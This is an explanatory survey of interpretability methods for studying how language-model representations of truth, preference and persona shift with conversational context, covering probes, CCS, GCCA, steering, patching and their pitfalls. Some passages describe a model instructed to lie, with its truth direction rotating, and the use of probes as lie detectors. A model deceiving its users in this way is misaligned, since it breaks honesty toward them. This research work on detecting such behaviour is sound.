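# Context-dependent internal representations in language models and whether they track behaviour

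## What does it mean for an internal representation to depend on context?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next. In doing so, it produces many intermediate numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of such networks, look for patterns in those numbers that match something a person would recognise, such as the truth of a sentence or the harmfulness of a request. Such a pattern is called an internal representation. It depends on context if the same sentence produces different patterns in different conversations. The model's weights were fixed during training, so only the preceding text differs between the conversations.

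### From text to activations

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in most models of interest. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out the picture of this process that much of the field uses. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from that vector and adds its result back, so at any depth the vector is the sum of its starting value and the outputs of all earlier layers. An activation is the state of this vector for one token at one layer. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

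A layer has two parts: a multi-layer perceptron, which processes each token separately, and attention, which mixes information between tokens. For each token, an attention head scores that token and all earlier ones for relevance, takes a weighted average of vectors computed from them, and adds the result to the token's residual stream. In a standard model, only attention moves information from one position to another, and *Sightline* (2026) bases its theory on this fact. As *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains, heads draw only on the current position and all preceding ones, so later text cannot change an activation that the model has already computed.

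The word "Yes" in reply to a question has the same starting vector everywhere, but within a few layers its activation also carries information from the question, any instructions above it and earlier exchanges. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) calculate that at token 101 in Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, the next prediction draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 heads, 80 layers, 100 positions), each carrying 128 numbers. Some dependence on context is therefore built into every activation, and activations are expected to differ between two conversations. The difference becomes interesting when it shows up in a measurable concept.

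### Directions, probes and steering

Most such measurements rest on the linear representation hypothesis. Park, Choe and Veitch formulate it in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models* as the claim that high-level concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. One can think of an activation with 5,000 entries as a point in a space with 5,000 axes. A direction is any straight line through that space, usually at an angle to all the axes. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "furriness". The further an activation lies along the furriness direction, the more strongly the model represents its input as involving fur. Activations for text about different cats lie in the same region because they are far along the directions for furriness, pointed ears and many other features.

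A probe is a simple classifier or regression that turns an activation into a score for a concept. A linear probe's score is *w · h + b*, where *w · h* is the sum of each entry of the activation *h* times the matching entry of the probe's direction *w*, and *b* is a constant. Researchers usually obtain *w* by training on labelled examples, such as true and false statements for a truth probe. They can then apply the probe unchanged to a new context (a frozen probe) or train a new one on activations from that context (a refitted probe).

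Steering works the other way, from activations to output. The experimenter adds a vector to the activations while the model is running and sees how the output changes. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) gives the common form as *h′ = h + αv*, where *v* is the direction and *α* the strength.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that *w* and *v* are different objects, although both are lists of numbers of the same length, and that the hypothesis is a family of claims. For example, if a change of units doubles the first entry of every activation, a steering vector's first entry must also double to produce the same shift, whereas a probe's first weight must halve to give the same score. So a concept can be decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it, along a direction that has little effect when used for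 steering.

A persona is the character a model is speaking as. By default, this is a helpful assistant, but a prompt can replace it with a historical figure or a villain. On-policy text is text that the tested model generated itself. Prefilling means putting words in the model's own turn as though it had written them, which lets an experimenter study the activations for an answer the model would rarely give.

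Beckmann and Butlin point out that tokens go through the same weights whether the model generates them (on-policy text) or receives them (supplied text). Two transcripts that match token for token therefore yield the same activations, whoever wrote them. But supplied text can take the model into conversations that it would have been unlikely to produce on its own.

### Three kinds of context dependence

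Suppose activations had only two entries, and a truth probe trained on statements with no preceding conversation had the axis (1, 0) and no constant term. A true statement has the activation (2, 0) and a false one has (−2, 0). The probe multiplies the first entry by 1 and the second by 0, so it scores the statements 2 and −2 and ranks the true one higher.

Adding a conversation before the same two statements can move their points. In one scenario they swap sides, with the true statement moving to (−2, 0) and the false one to (2, 0). The frozen probe still gives strong scores, but in the wrong order. In another scenario the true statement moves to (0, 2) and the false one to (0, −2), so the frozen probe scores both at zero. The points are still as far apart as before, and a refitted probe with the axis (0, 1) separates them without error, so it would be wrong to conclude from the frozen probe's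 scores that the model had stopped distinguishing true from false. The table gives the results, with AUROC as the measure of ranking (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, 0 is fully reversed).

| Position of true / false statement | Frozen probe scores | Frozen AUROC | Refitted axis | Refitted AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) / (−2, 0) | 2 / −2 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (−2, 0) / (2, 0) | −2 / 2 | 0 | (−1, 0) | 1 |
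| (0, 2) / (0, −2) | 0 / 0 | 0.5 | (0, 1) | 1 |

The swap is the simplest case of *movement along a direction*, in which the axis keeps its meaning but the items change position on it. The quarter turn is a case of *rotation*, in which the axis that represents the concept changes. Researchers measure rotation by the cosine between the old and new directions, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

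If the rotation continues past a quarter turn to a half turn, the true statement ends up at (−2, 0) and the false one at (2, 0), exactly where the swap puts them. Telling the two descriptions apart therefore requires other statements. If sentences about basic science stay where they were while sentences about the topic of conversation change sides, the axis still means what it did for the science sentences, and only the topic sentences have moved. If everything turns together, rotation is the better description.

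Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) reported the selective pattern in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They replayed a conversation about machine consciousness to Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, and tracked yes/no answers along a fixed factuality direction. Answers to questions about the model's own consciousness switched sides, while answers to generic questions mostly stayed on the same side.

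The clearest case of rotation comes from *Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual statements, first with an instruction to be honest and again with an instruction to lie, and computed a separate truth direction for each condition at each layer. The two directions were roughly parallel where true and false statements first separated, at right angles deeper in the model, and nearly opposite by the later layers.

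A concept's direction changes from layer to layer even when the context stays the same. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) covers 17 concepts in 29 models and compares each concept's direction at the beginning and end of the layers in which the model assembles it. The mean cosine was only 0.285, far below the agreement between two independent estimates of one direction at one layer, so noisy estimation does not explain the difference. A comparison between contexts therefore has to hold the layer fixed, as Yang and colleagues did, or researchers will mistake ordinary processing for an effect of the conversation.

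The direction that encodes a concept may change when the subject matter changes, even without an instruction to deceive. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compares probes that separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones on different question sets. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The exception was the pair for two sets of similar trivia questions, at above 0.7. However, a probe may have learned a feature that only correlates with the concept in its training data. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, distinguish this possibility from the model encoding the concept differently in different settings. A low cosine similarity, or a frozen probe that fails in a new setting, is compatible with both.

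The remaining kind of context dependence, *rearrangement*, changes which concepts are near each other, rather than anything about a single concept axis. For example, if "apple" is at (0, 0), "pear" at (1, 0) and "car" at (5, 0), a prompt describing a world in which apples are next to cars might move "car" to (1, 0) and "pear" to (5, 0). A rotation could not do this because it preserves all distances.

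In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) assigned 36 common words at random to the points of a six-by-six grid. They gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B long sequences of words produced by wandering from neighbour to neighbour on the grid. The model was never shown the grid, but with enough context it gave higher scores to words that were neighbours on it, and its activations traced a straighter path through a fresh walk. This is partial evidence of a new geometry, because straightness describes the shape of a sequence and does not capture all the distances between representations. The same measure behaved inconsistently when the prompt held worked question-and-answer examples instead of walks.

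Real conversations can mix these kinds. When the topic statements switch sides and the science statements don't move, a true statement about the topic ends up farther from the true science statements it used to be near, so the statements are also slightly rearranged relative to each other.

### What counts as behaviour

In this research, behaviour means anything measurable in the model's output. The simplest measure is whether the model correctly answers a question with a known answer, which Lampinen and colleagues recorded alongside the model's activations. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly offered the model a choice of two tasks and recorded which one it carried out. They then used thousands of these choices to fit a utility score for each task.

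Refusal of harmful requests is another common measure. Karlekar and colleagues compare the probabilities the model assigns to the opening words of a refusal and of a compliant reply, and they also have a second language model judge freely generated text. The probabilities can shift substantially before the text changes, so the two methods can disagree about whether behaviour has changed.

A single reply may also be a poor guide to what the model will do next. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) therefore tested whether models stand by their claims. They prefilled a false claim that a historical figure would have accepted, then challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree". In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. A Llama model fine-tuned to speak as such figures took on their identity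 almost every time but usually failed to defend their false beliefs.

Something like belief can be studied without examining a model's activations. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 differently worded requests for judgements and decisions about each of 500 cases in each of three domains. They then tested whether one hidden number per case, inferred from some of the outputs, could predict the rest. For the most capable models, it predicted them well. This sets a standard for work on activations, because a probe should improve on predictions of future behaviour made from past behaviour alone.

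### The central question

A change inside the model may accompany a change in behaviour, predict it, or cause it. Measuring both before and after a conversation is enough to show that they occur together. Lampinen and colleagues did this, but their main measurements come from the "Yes" or "No" token of an answer already in place, and an activation computed after an answer cannot have produced it. To show that the internal change predicts behaviour, the activation has to come before the behaviour, and the forecast has to hold for cases that weren't used to fit the probe.

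A causal claim requires an intervention, such as steering or activation patching, which replaces activations from one run with those from another. But an intervention can change behaviour without showing that a particular representation caused the change. Yang and colleagues patched the output of a few attention heads from runs with the lying instruction into honest runs. The model's answers shifted towards lying, and the truth direction also rotated. They concluded that the behaviour and the rotation probably share a cause, but that they had not shown that the rotation makes the model lie.

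## How are context-dependent directions and subspaces found?

Researchers usually write examples that differ in the concept of interest, choose the token and layer at which to read activations, fit a direction, test it on held-out examples, and apply it in a new conversation. Mistakes in the early steps carry over to the last one. If the true statements in a training set also sound more plausible than the false ones, the direction may track plausibility rather than truth. A change in the score along that direction during a conversation could then mean only that a claim has become more plausible in context.

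### Building the contrast

Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was right. After removing ambiguous cases by hand, they ran every question twice, once with "Yes" as the reply and once with "No". Because each word is right as often as it is wrong, a probe can't identify the factual answers from the word alone.

Plausibility is harder to separate from truth. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used statements such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". The probability that Llama 2 70B assigned to these statements correlated with their truth at 0.85. For versions with "not", the correlation was −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though it makes the statement false. Training probes on both versions weakens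 the link between truth and plausibility, and these probes generalised better to other datasets.

A contrast can also fail to separate truth from the answer that the conversation calls for. Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and to give the opposite of the real answer to every question. A direction they had fitted without any preceding conversation then reversed. For their main experiments, they therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training set and kept the factual labels.

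### Choosing the token and layer

Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to decide where in the model to read activations. They gave a model the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", followed by "This statement is:", and replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from a run on the same statement about Toronto. Replacements at three places pushed the model towards "TRUE": the city name, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt.

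They read the activations at the statement's closing punctuation mark, after the model has processed the whole claim. The last word also comes late enough, but its activation carries a lot of information about the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" sometimes clustered together whether they were true or false.

Lampinen and colleagues read the model's representations at the answer token, "Yes" or "No", so they could score both answers, including one the model would never have given. Their steering experiments needed a position that could still affect the answer, so they fitted another direction at the token before it. Because there is no answer yet at that token, this second direction separates questions whose correct answer is yes from those whose correct answer is no, rather than correct replies from incorrect ones. Findings at one token may therefore not hold at the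 other.

Gilg and colleagues study preferences between tasks by reading the model's activations at the marker that closes the user's turn, when the model has seen the whole task but has not started its reply. On Gemma 3 27B, this position and the two others they tried at the boundary between turns performed almost equally well, and an average over the words of the task did worse. Studies of personas often average over the whole reply instead, which suits a property that persists from word to word but would blur a brief change.

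To choose a layer, researchers typically fit a probe at many layers and keep the layer whose probe does best on held-out examples. That layer may be a poor place to intervene. For example, Gilg and colleagues' probe predicted preferences best at layer 32, but steering worked best at layer 23.

The rule for selecting a layer can also affect the result. Lampinen and colleagues chose their layer partly by how well it classified generic questions within the conversations they were studying. This favours layers where generic questions can still be classified well, which could explain some of the stability they reported for those questions. It probably doesn't explain the contrast with the topic questions, because the sets of questions kept the same order at every layer they analysed.

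### Fitting to true and false labels

The simplest method is the difference of means, *w = μ⁺ − μ⁻*, where *μ⁺* is the average activation of the true examples and *μ⁻* that of the false ones. Logistic regression models the probability that an example with activation *h* is true as *σ(w · h + b)*, where *σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)* maps any score to a value between 0 and 1. It fits *w* and *b* to maximise the probability of the training labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. Both methods need a label for every example.

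Difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions even with perfect labels. Suppose that truth adds (2, 0) to an activation and falsehood adds (−2, 0). Another feature, such as whether the sentence concerns a famous place, adds (3, 3) when present and (−3, −3) when absent. The difference of means is (4, 0), while logistic regression without a penalty converges to the direction (1, −1), which leaves the widest gap between the classes.

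| Statement | Activation | Score along (4, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, famous place | (5, 3) | 20 | 2 |
| True, other place | (−1, −3) | −4 | 2 |
| False, famous place | (1, 3) | 4 | −2 |
| False, other place | (−5, −3) | −20 | −2 |

The difference of means recovers the axis along which truth moves the activation, but ranks one false statement above a true one. Logistic regression classifies all four statements correctly because it cancels the effect of fame, but its direction is 45 degrees away from the truth axis. Marks and Tegmark describe this as a weakness of logistic regression for finding concept directions. They also give a corrected difference of means, *Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)*, where *Σ* describes how the activation's entries vary together within each class. This correction tilts the boundary in the same way as logistic regression, and they applied it only to new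 examples from the dataset they had fitted it on.

The method used to find a direction can affect how well it steers a model. When Marks and Tegmark added the difference-of-means direction from city statements to Llama 2 13B's activations for false statements about Spanish words, the model's true-or-false output moved 77% of the way to its usual output for true ones. The logistic regression direction moved it only 13%, although the two probes classified these statements about equally well.

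The difference of means picks up every feature whose average differs between the classes, which is its typical failure. If most of the true statements had concerned famous places, *w* would have pointed partly towards fame. Logistic regression can also exploit such a correlation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also includes a support vector machine, which maximises the gap between the classes, and a small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries but gives no single direction to follow through a conversation.

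### Fitting to choices

Preferences have no true or false labels, so researchers estimate a number for each option from the model's own choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, treat the utility of each option as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ²*. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

*P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))*,

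where *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better option about 84% of the time. The fitting procedure looks for the means and variances that best explain thousands of choices. Mazeika and colleagues present each pair in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first.

A single scale makes sense only if the choices roughly follow one ranking. In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, with *x* preferred to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) instead checks whether the fitted utilities predict at least 85% of held-out choices, and all 28 of its fits passed. The paper still reports a gap between utilities and behaviour when the prize for the best work in a competition is a high-utility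 or low-utility outcome, so utilities can summarise a model's choices without governing what it does elsewhere.

Ridge regression then finds a direction that predicts the utilities from activations, by minimising

*Σᵢ (μᵢ − w · hᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖²*.

The first term is the squared prediction error over all tasks, and the second penalises large weights. Gilg and colleagues had 4,000 training tasks but 5,376 entries in each activation, so without the penalty the weights could fit the training utilities exactly. They used another 1,000 tasks to choose *α* and 1,000 more for testing. The typical failure is to learn what kind of task a prompt contains, because the topic partly predicts the utilities when they are high for mathematics and low for harmful requests.

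### Finding directions without labelling the concept

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. To apply it to personas, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, prompted three open-weight models to play 275 roles and collected 1,200 replies for each. A second language model judged whether each reply expressed the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the replies that passed to get a vector *vₚ* for each persona, and subtracted the mean of all the vectors to get *ṽₚ*. The first component is the unit vector *u* that maximises

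*Σₚ (u · ṽₚ)²*.

No one has to label the roles as similar or dissimilar to an assistant. Even so, in all three models the first component had characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and roles such as reviewers and consultants at the other, with the default assistant near the reviewers and consultants.

PCA's weakness is that its result depends on which personas are in the set. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) selected eight deceptive personas, seven honest ones and a default assistant. The first component separated deception from honesty, as expected from a set with two opposed groups. Their transfer results are more informative. For most pairs of datasets, probes trained on scores on the first three components generalised better than probes trained on full activations.

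Lu and colleagues warn that the first component may not correspond to the assistant in every model. They recommend using a difference of means, which subtracts the average role vector from the default assistant's average activation. In their three models, the cosine similarity between this difference and the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses logic in place of labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, paired each question with both "Yes" and "No". They subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No", to remove the effect of the word itself. A probe then assigns each answer a probability of being true, *p⁺* for yes and *p⁻* for no. Training minimises the average over questions of

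*L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²*.

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises giving 0.5 to everything. With *p⁺* = 0.9 and *p⁻* = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25. Swapping the 0.9 and the 0.2 also gives 0.05, so CCS can't determine which end of its direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy on the test set. On average, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers.

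Features other than truth can also satisfy this loss. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that for any yes/no property of the questions, some probe tracks that property and achieves the lowest possible loss. They appended "Banana" or "Shed" at random to film reviews, and many CCS runs learned to detect the word instead of whether the review was positive. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, CCS predicted her opinion.

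That failure is serious for research on conversations, which often contain many opinions. When Lampinen and colleagues repeated their analysis with CCS, they kept only the 70 of 100 runs that classified generic questions with at least 90% accuracy in an empty context. After a long conversation, many of these runs did worse than chance even on generic questions. Poor CCS scores on the topic of conversation are therefore weak evidence that the model has changed its representation of that topic in particular. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) adds that it is unclear how stable CCS is under rephrasing and negation, and proposes ways to measure this.

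### Finding a subspace shared across prompts

Generalised canonical correlation analysis (GCCA) looks for structure that several sets of activations have in common, while allowing each set its own directions. Suppose researchers run the same items through several prompts. For each prompt *c*, the matrix *X_c* has one row per item, containing its activation. GCCA finds a common set of coordinates *G* for the items and a set of directions *W_c* for each prompt that minimise

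*Σ_c ‖G − X_c W_c‖²*, subject to *GᵀG = I*.

The condition on *G* prevents the method from setting everything to zero. GCCA needs no concept labels, but the items must match across prompts.

The sets can be languages rather than prompts, as in *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (2026). In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) aligned the layers of a model as it named objects from descriptions, then compared the resulting subspaces between prompts.

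Researchers can use the older canonical correlation analysis when there are only two sets. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) applies it to the same words read in different image contexts, and *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) applies it to proofs written in ordinary language and in symbols.

The main danger is spurious agreement, where unrelated prompts appear to match because the activations have more entries than there are items, so some combination of entries can reproduce almost any coordinates. Both two-set studies first reduced the activations with PCA. Xu and colleagues also shuffled the items independently in each layer, 500 times, and kept only dimensions with stronger alignment than 95% of the shuffled versions. They acknowledge that their procedure can miss information that is nonlinear, varies little, or appears in only some layers.

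GCCA can align two prompts well even when the truth direction differs between them. If the truth axis rotates by 90 degrees from one prompt to the other, GCCA can fit a different direction to each, and the alignment can still be perfect. If true and false statements swap sides along the axis, GCCA can reverse the direction for one prompt, and the swap won't show in the alignment.

Researchers therefore have to compare the *W_c* matrices as well. Xu and colleagues used the mean squared cosine of the angles between subspaces, which is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. The overlap between prompts grew as they added worked examples, up to about 24 examples. When a prompt defines its own graph of related words, researchers can also compute the Dirichlet energy, which is low if neighbours on the graph have similar activations.

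### Testing on held-out topics and against a text encoder

Held-out examples show whether a probe has memorised its training set, but they usually share the training set's accidental correlations. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained on 13 of their 14 topics and tested on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The probes still predicted utilities well in the new topic, which they could not have done if they had only learned the average utility of each training topic.

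They also removed the probe's direction from the activations, fitted another probe to what remained, and repeated the process. The later probes did almost as well as the first on familiar topics, but accuracy on unseen topics collapsed after the first removal. We therefore can't tell from accuracy on familiar topics whether a probe has found a general preference direction or a collection of topic cues.

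Features that cut across topics, such as task difficulty, could still explain the probe's success on unseen topics. To test for this, Gilg and colleagues passed the tasks through a text encoder, a separate model that turns text into a vector describing its content, and trained a linear probe on those vectors to predict the same utilities. If this second probe had done as well as the original, task content would have been enough to explain the original's accuracy. It did worse, particularly on unseen topics.

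This rules out an explanation based only on the descriptive features that the encoder makes linearly available, but the tested model might simply encode more descriptive detail about tasks than the encoder does. Gilg and colleagues also note that the encoder is not purely descriptive, because training on utilities may pick out evaluative features in its vectors. At the end of the user's turn, the encoder separated harmful from benign tasks better than their preference probe did.

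### Scoring a new conversation

To follow a fixed direction through a conversation, Lampinen and colleagues used a margin score:

*margin = Σᵢ [s(qᵢ, correct answer) − s(qᵢ, wrong answer)]*,

where *s* is the frozen probe's score for an answer to question *qᵢ*. Suppose the correct and wrong answers score 2 and −3 for one question, and 1 and −1 for another. The differences are 5 and 2, so the margin is 7. After a conversation the scores are −1 and 2 for the first question, and 0 and 1 for the second. The differences are now −3 and −1, and the margin is −4. The probe ranks the wrong answer higher on both questions, but finding out whether the model or the probe is responsible requires checks on the labels and a refitted probe.

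The margin doesn't change when all answers shift equally. If the conversation had instead lowered all four original scores by 3, the margin would still be 7, but a lie detector that flagged every score below zero would flag both correct answers. Lampinen and colleagues saw some of this in their conversation about consciousness, where answers swapped places and also moved towards the non-factual side overall. A general shift towards "Yes" also cancels out if yes and no are correct equally often, because it raises the margin on half the questions and lowers it by the same amount on the other half.

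The margin is a sum, so it grows with the number of questions, and comparisons need the same question set or an average. The sum can also hide disagreement between questions. For example, differences of 2, 2, 2 and −9 give a margin of −3, even though the probe ranks the correct answer higher on three of the four questions.

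## How can one test whether a representation affects behaviour?

A probe can read a concept from a model's activations even if the model does not use it. *Line of Sight* (2025), which studies models that take images and text, raises this problem and so tests whether steering the models with its directions changes their captions. Steering is one of several ways to link a representation to behaviour, and these methods differ in how strong their evidence can be.

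### Four tests

The weakest test is correlation across contexts. Researchers run a model through many conversations and check whether a probe's average score rises and falls with some measure of behaviour, such as the share of questions the model answers correctly. A third factor can produce such a correlation. For example, longer conversations might lower both the probe's score and the model's accuracy for unrelated reasons.

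Predicting behaviour on each question is a harder test than matching the average. Suppose a conversation reduces a model's correct answers from 100 out of 100 to 60, and a truth probe now ranks the wrong answer higher on 40 questions. The averages match, but if the probe's 40 questions were unrelated to the model's 40 errors, about 16 questions would still appear in both sets by chance. The overlap has to be well above 16 to show that the probe predicts which questions the model will get wrong.

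*Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) compares a representation with behaviour across 33 phrases. Language models, like people, accept "I know what he looked down and saw" more readily than "I know what he hates art and loves". The paper finds directions that separate clear cases of each type, then measures where the 33 phrases fall along them. A phrase's average position correlated with how readily the model accepted it, and this held for in-between phrases that were not used to find the directions.

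Researchers can also change behaviour deliberately, with an instruction, a persona or further training, and check whether the representation changes too. They can keep the rest of the prompt fixed, so fewer other factors could explain a match. Whether the representation should change depends on the concept. If researchers tell a model to lie, a measure of its upcoming answer should change, while a measure of what it represents as true should ideally stay the same. The instruction could still affect the representation and the behaviour separately, as may have happened when Yang and colleagues told their model to lie.

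The strongest test is to alter the representation and keep the prompt the same. If the answers then change, the altered activations caused the change.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, place such tests on a ladder of evidence from the study of causation. The lowest rung is association, which includes correlation and prediction. The next is intervention, and the highest is counterfactual claims about what would have happened on one particular prompt. For example, if a probe predicts refusals, researchers can say that refusal is decodable at that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they can say that this intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, roughly half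 could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", so it measures loose wording more than false findings.

### Three ways to alter a representation

Steering adds a vector, *h′ = h + αv*. Removing a direction subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

*h′ = h − (v · h)v*,

where *v* has length 1. Afterwards the activation scores zero along *v*.

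Patching a subspace replaces part of an activation with the matching part from another run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, give the formula for patching from prompt *A* into prompt *B*:

*h′_B = h_B + VVᵀ(h_A − h_B)*.

The columns of *V* are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace, and multiplying by *VVᵀ* keeps only the part of a vector that lies in that subspace. For a single direction, the formula becomes *h′_B = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B)v*. The table applies all three operations to the activation (3, 4), with *v* = (1, 0).

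| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Steering with *α* = 2 | (5, 4) |
| Removing the direction | (0, 4) |
| Patching from a run with activation (−1, 7) | (−1, 4) |

Patching is particularly useful for studying context. Researchers can run the same question with and without a preceding conversation, then patch a truth subspace from the run with the conversation into the run without it. If this changes the answer in the same way the conversation did, the subspace can carry at least some of the conversation's effect.

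A successful patch shows that the change was sufficient to alter the output. As Joshi and colleagues stress, it doesn't show that the model needs that subspace, because other routes may produce the same behaviour. Removing the direction partly tests whether the model needs it, but a null result is hard to interpret because other components sometimes compensate for the loss of one the model normally uses. Removal also sets the score along *v* to zero, which can be abnormal. If activations normally score between 10 and 12, replacing the score with 11 removes the variation while disturbing the model less.

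### Controls

Adding a large enough vector in any direction may change what a model writes, so researchers repeat the intervention with random vectors of the same length. In GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 entries, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03, so a random vector has almost no component along the direction fitted to the concept. If random vectors change behaviour as much as the fitted direction does, the concept doesn't explain the effect.

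Random vectors can be too weak a control, because they may have little effect on later layers. Boguraev and Mahowald used a stricter one. At every token position and layer, they fitted a second direction to the same sentence pairs with the labels flipped, and reported how much more effective the real direction was. They repeated this with five random seeds.

Coherence checks test whether steering has damaged the model. A model that produces gibberish no longer refuses harmful requests, but it does not comply with them either. To detect such damage, researchers can read the steered text and test the model on unrelated questions. If steering along a truth direction reduces accuracy on arithmetic as much as on the topic of interest, it has probably disrupted the model's general processing.

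Testing several strengths also helps. If a direction controls a behaviour, the effect should grow with *α* over some range, and a negative *α* will usually have the opposite effect. An effect that appears only at extreme strengths is suspect. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that some experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15.

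Even ordinary patches can produce activations that the model would never compute on its own. Suppose the normal activations for some class of inputs fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues found such departures from the normal range when using three common intervention methods. They call a departure harmless if it has no effect on later layers, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Which departures matter depends on the claim being tested. For example, an unusual pathway may not matter to someone who only wants to control the model's output.

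Finally, the intervention should act at the same token and layer that the probe reads. Gilg and colleagues' preference probe worked best at a later layer than their steering did, so steering successfully at the earlier layer doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads at the later one. If steering works elsewhere but not where the probe reads, the probe may be detecting a by-product of the computation.

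### The subspace-patching illusion

Makelov and colleagues describe how a patch can produce the expected output by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose a layer's activations have two entries, (*x₁*, *x₂*). The first differs between two prompts but doesn't affect anything later in the model. The layer's effect on the output equals *x₂*, which is 0 on all normal prompts. Prompt *A* gives (1, 0) and prompt *B* gives (−1, 0), so the effect is 0 for both.

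A researcher now patches from *A* into *B* along the diagonal direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The activation for *A* has a component of 1/√2 along *v*, and the activation for *B* has a component of −1/√2, a difference of √2. The patch therefore adds √2*v* = (1, 1) to the activation for *B*, which changes it from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes from 0 to 1.

| Patch from *A* into *B* | Patched activation | Output |
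|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| *x₁* only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| *x₂* only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

*x₁* differs between the prompts and *x₂* affects the output, but neither entry does both. The diagonal direction combines the two entries, so patching along it changes the output. Someone who tried only this patch would conclude that the layer passes the difference between the prompts on to the output. Patching the whole activation shows that it doesn't.

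Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, whom the model has to name. The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once, and the model finds it partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second. To look for a direction carrying this information, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find the direction that, when patched, best produces a chosen change in the output. They searched the hidden activations of one multi-layer perceptron, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and the residual stream after the same layer.

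The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means that, on average, the patch made the model prefer the wrong name.

| Patch | Perceptron | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Along the direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Along the part of it that later weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the perceptron, most of the effect vanished when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, but in the residual stream the effect remained. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect in a copy of the perceptron with random weights, so finding such a direction is little evidence of what the layer has learned. They recommend searching in the residual stream, because all earlier contributions at a token position pass through it and none can bypass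 the patch. Most of the directions discussed so far are in the residual stream, so they are less exposed to this problem.
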